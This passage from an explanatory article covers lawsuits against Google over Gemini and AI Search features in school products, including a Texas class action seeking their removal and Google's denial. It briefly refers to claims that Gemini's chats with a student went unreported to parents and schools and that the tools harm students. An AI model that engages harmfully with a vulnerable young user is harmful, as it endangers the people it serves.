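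Switching AI off also deprives students who benefit from it, and it doesn't block AI on students' own phones. A district would be making a serious mistake if it blocked AI Mode and then canceled its monitoring software because it thought the danger had gone. Students wrote about suicide in documents and emails long before chatbots existed.

### The parents' class action

The parents who sued Google in Texas on December 1 want a court to order the company to disable the AI features in its education products, an option Google refuses to give schools. The defendants are Google, its parent company Alphabet, and its AI laboratory DeepMind, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). Tech Justice Law and the EdTech Law Center, which also represents Emma's family, are two of the four firms and legal groups behind the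 case.

The complaint alleges psychological, educational, economic and privacy harms, and calls Google's AI tools "dangerous and defective". It also accuses the company of using a "gateway strategy" to introduce young people to AI, according to Rogelberg. Google denies that its AI threatens safety or learning. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company works closely with medical experts to test its models, including on crisis support, and that its school tools aren't meant to maximize screen time.

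The aims of the two lawsuits could conflict slightly. Emma's lawyers want to prove that Google should have warned parents and schools about what Gemini was doing. The Texas plaintiffs want Gemini removed from school products altogether, which would leave no chats to warn anyone about. An order to remove it would go further than many schools want, because some teachers would lose tools they use. A narrower order requiring Google to offer Search without AI Mode and AI Overviews would address most of the schools' complaints.

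The plaintiffs are a long way from getting either. A judge first has to decide whether the parents from eight states can represent millions of others, and Google will probably try to have the case dismissed before then. Google's new policy is due to start early in 2027, so most schools will have to choose between Search with AI and no Google Search well before the court rules.
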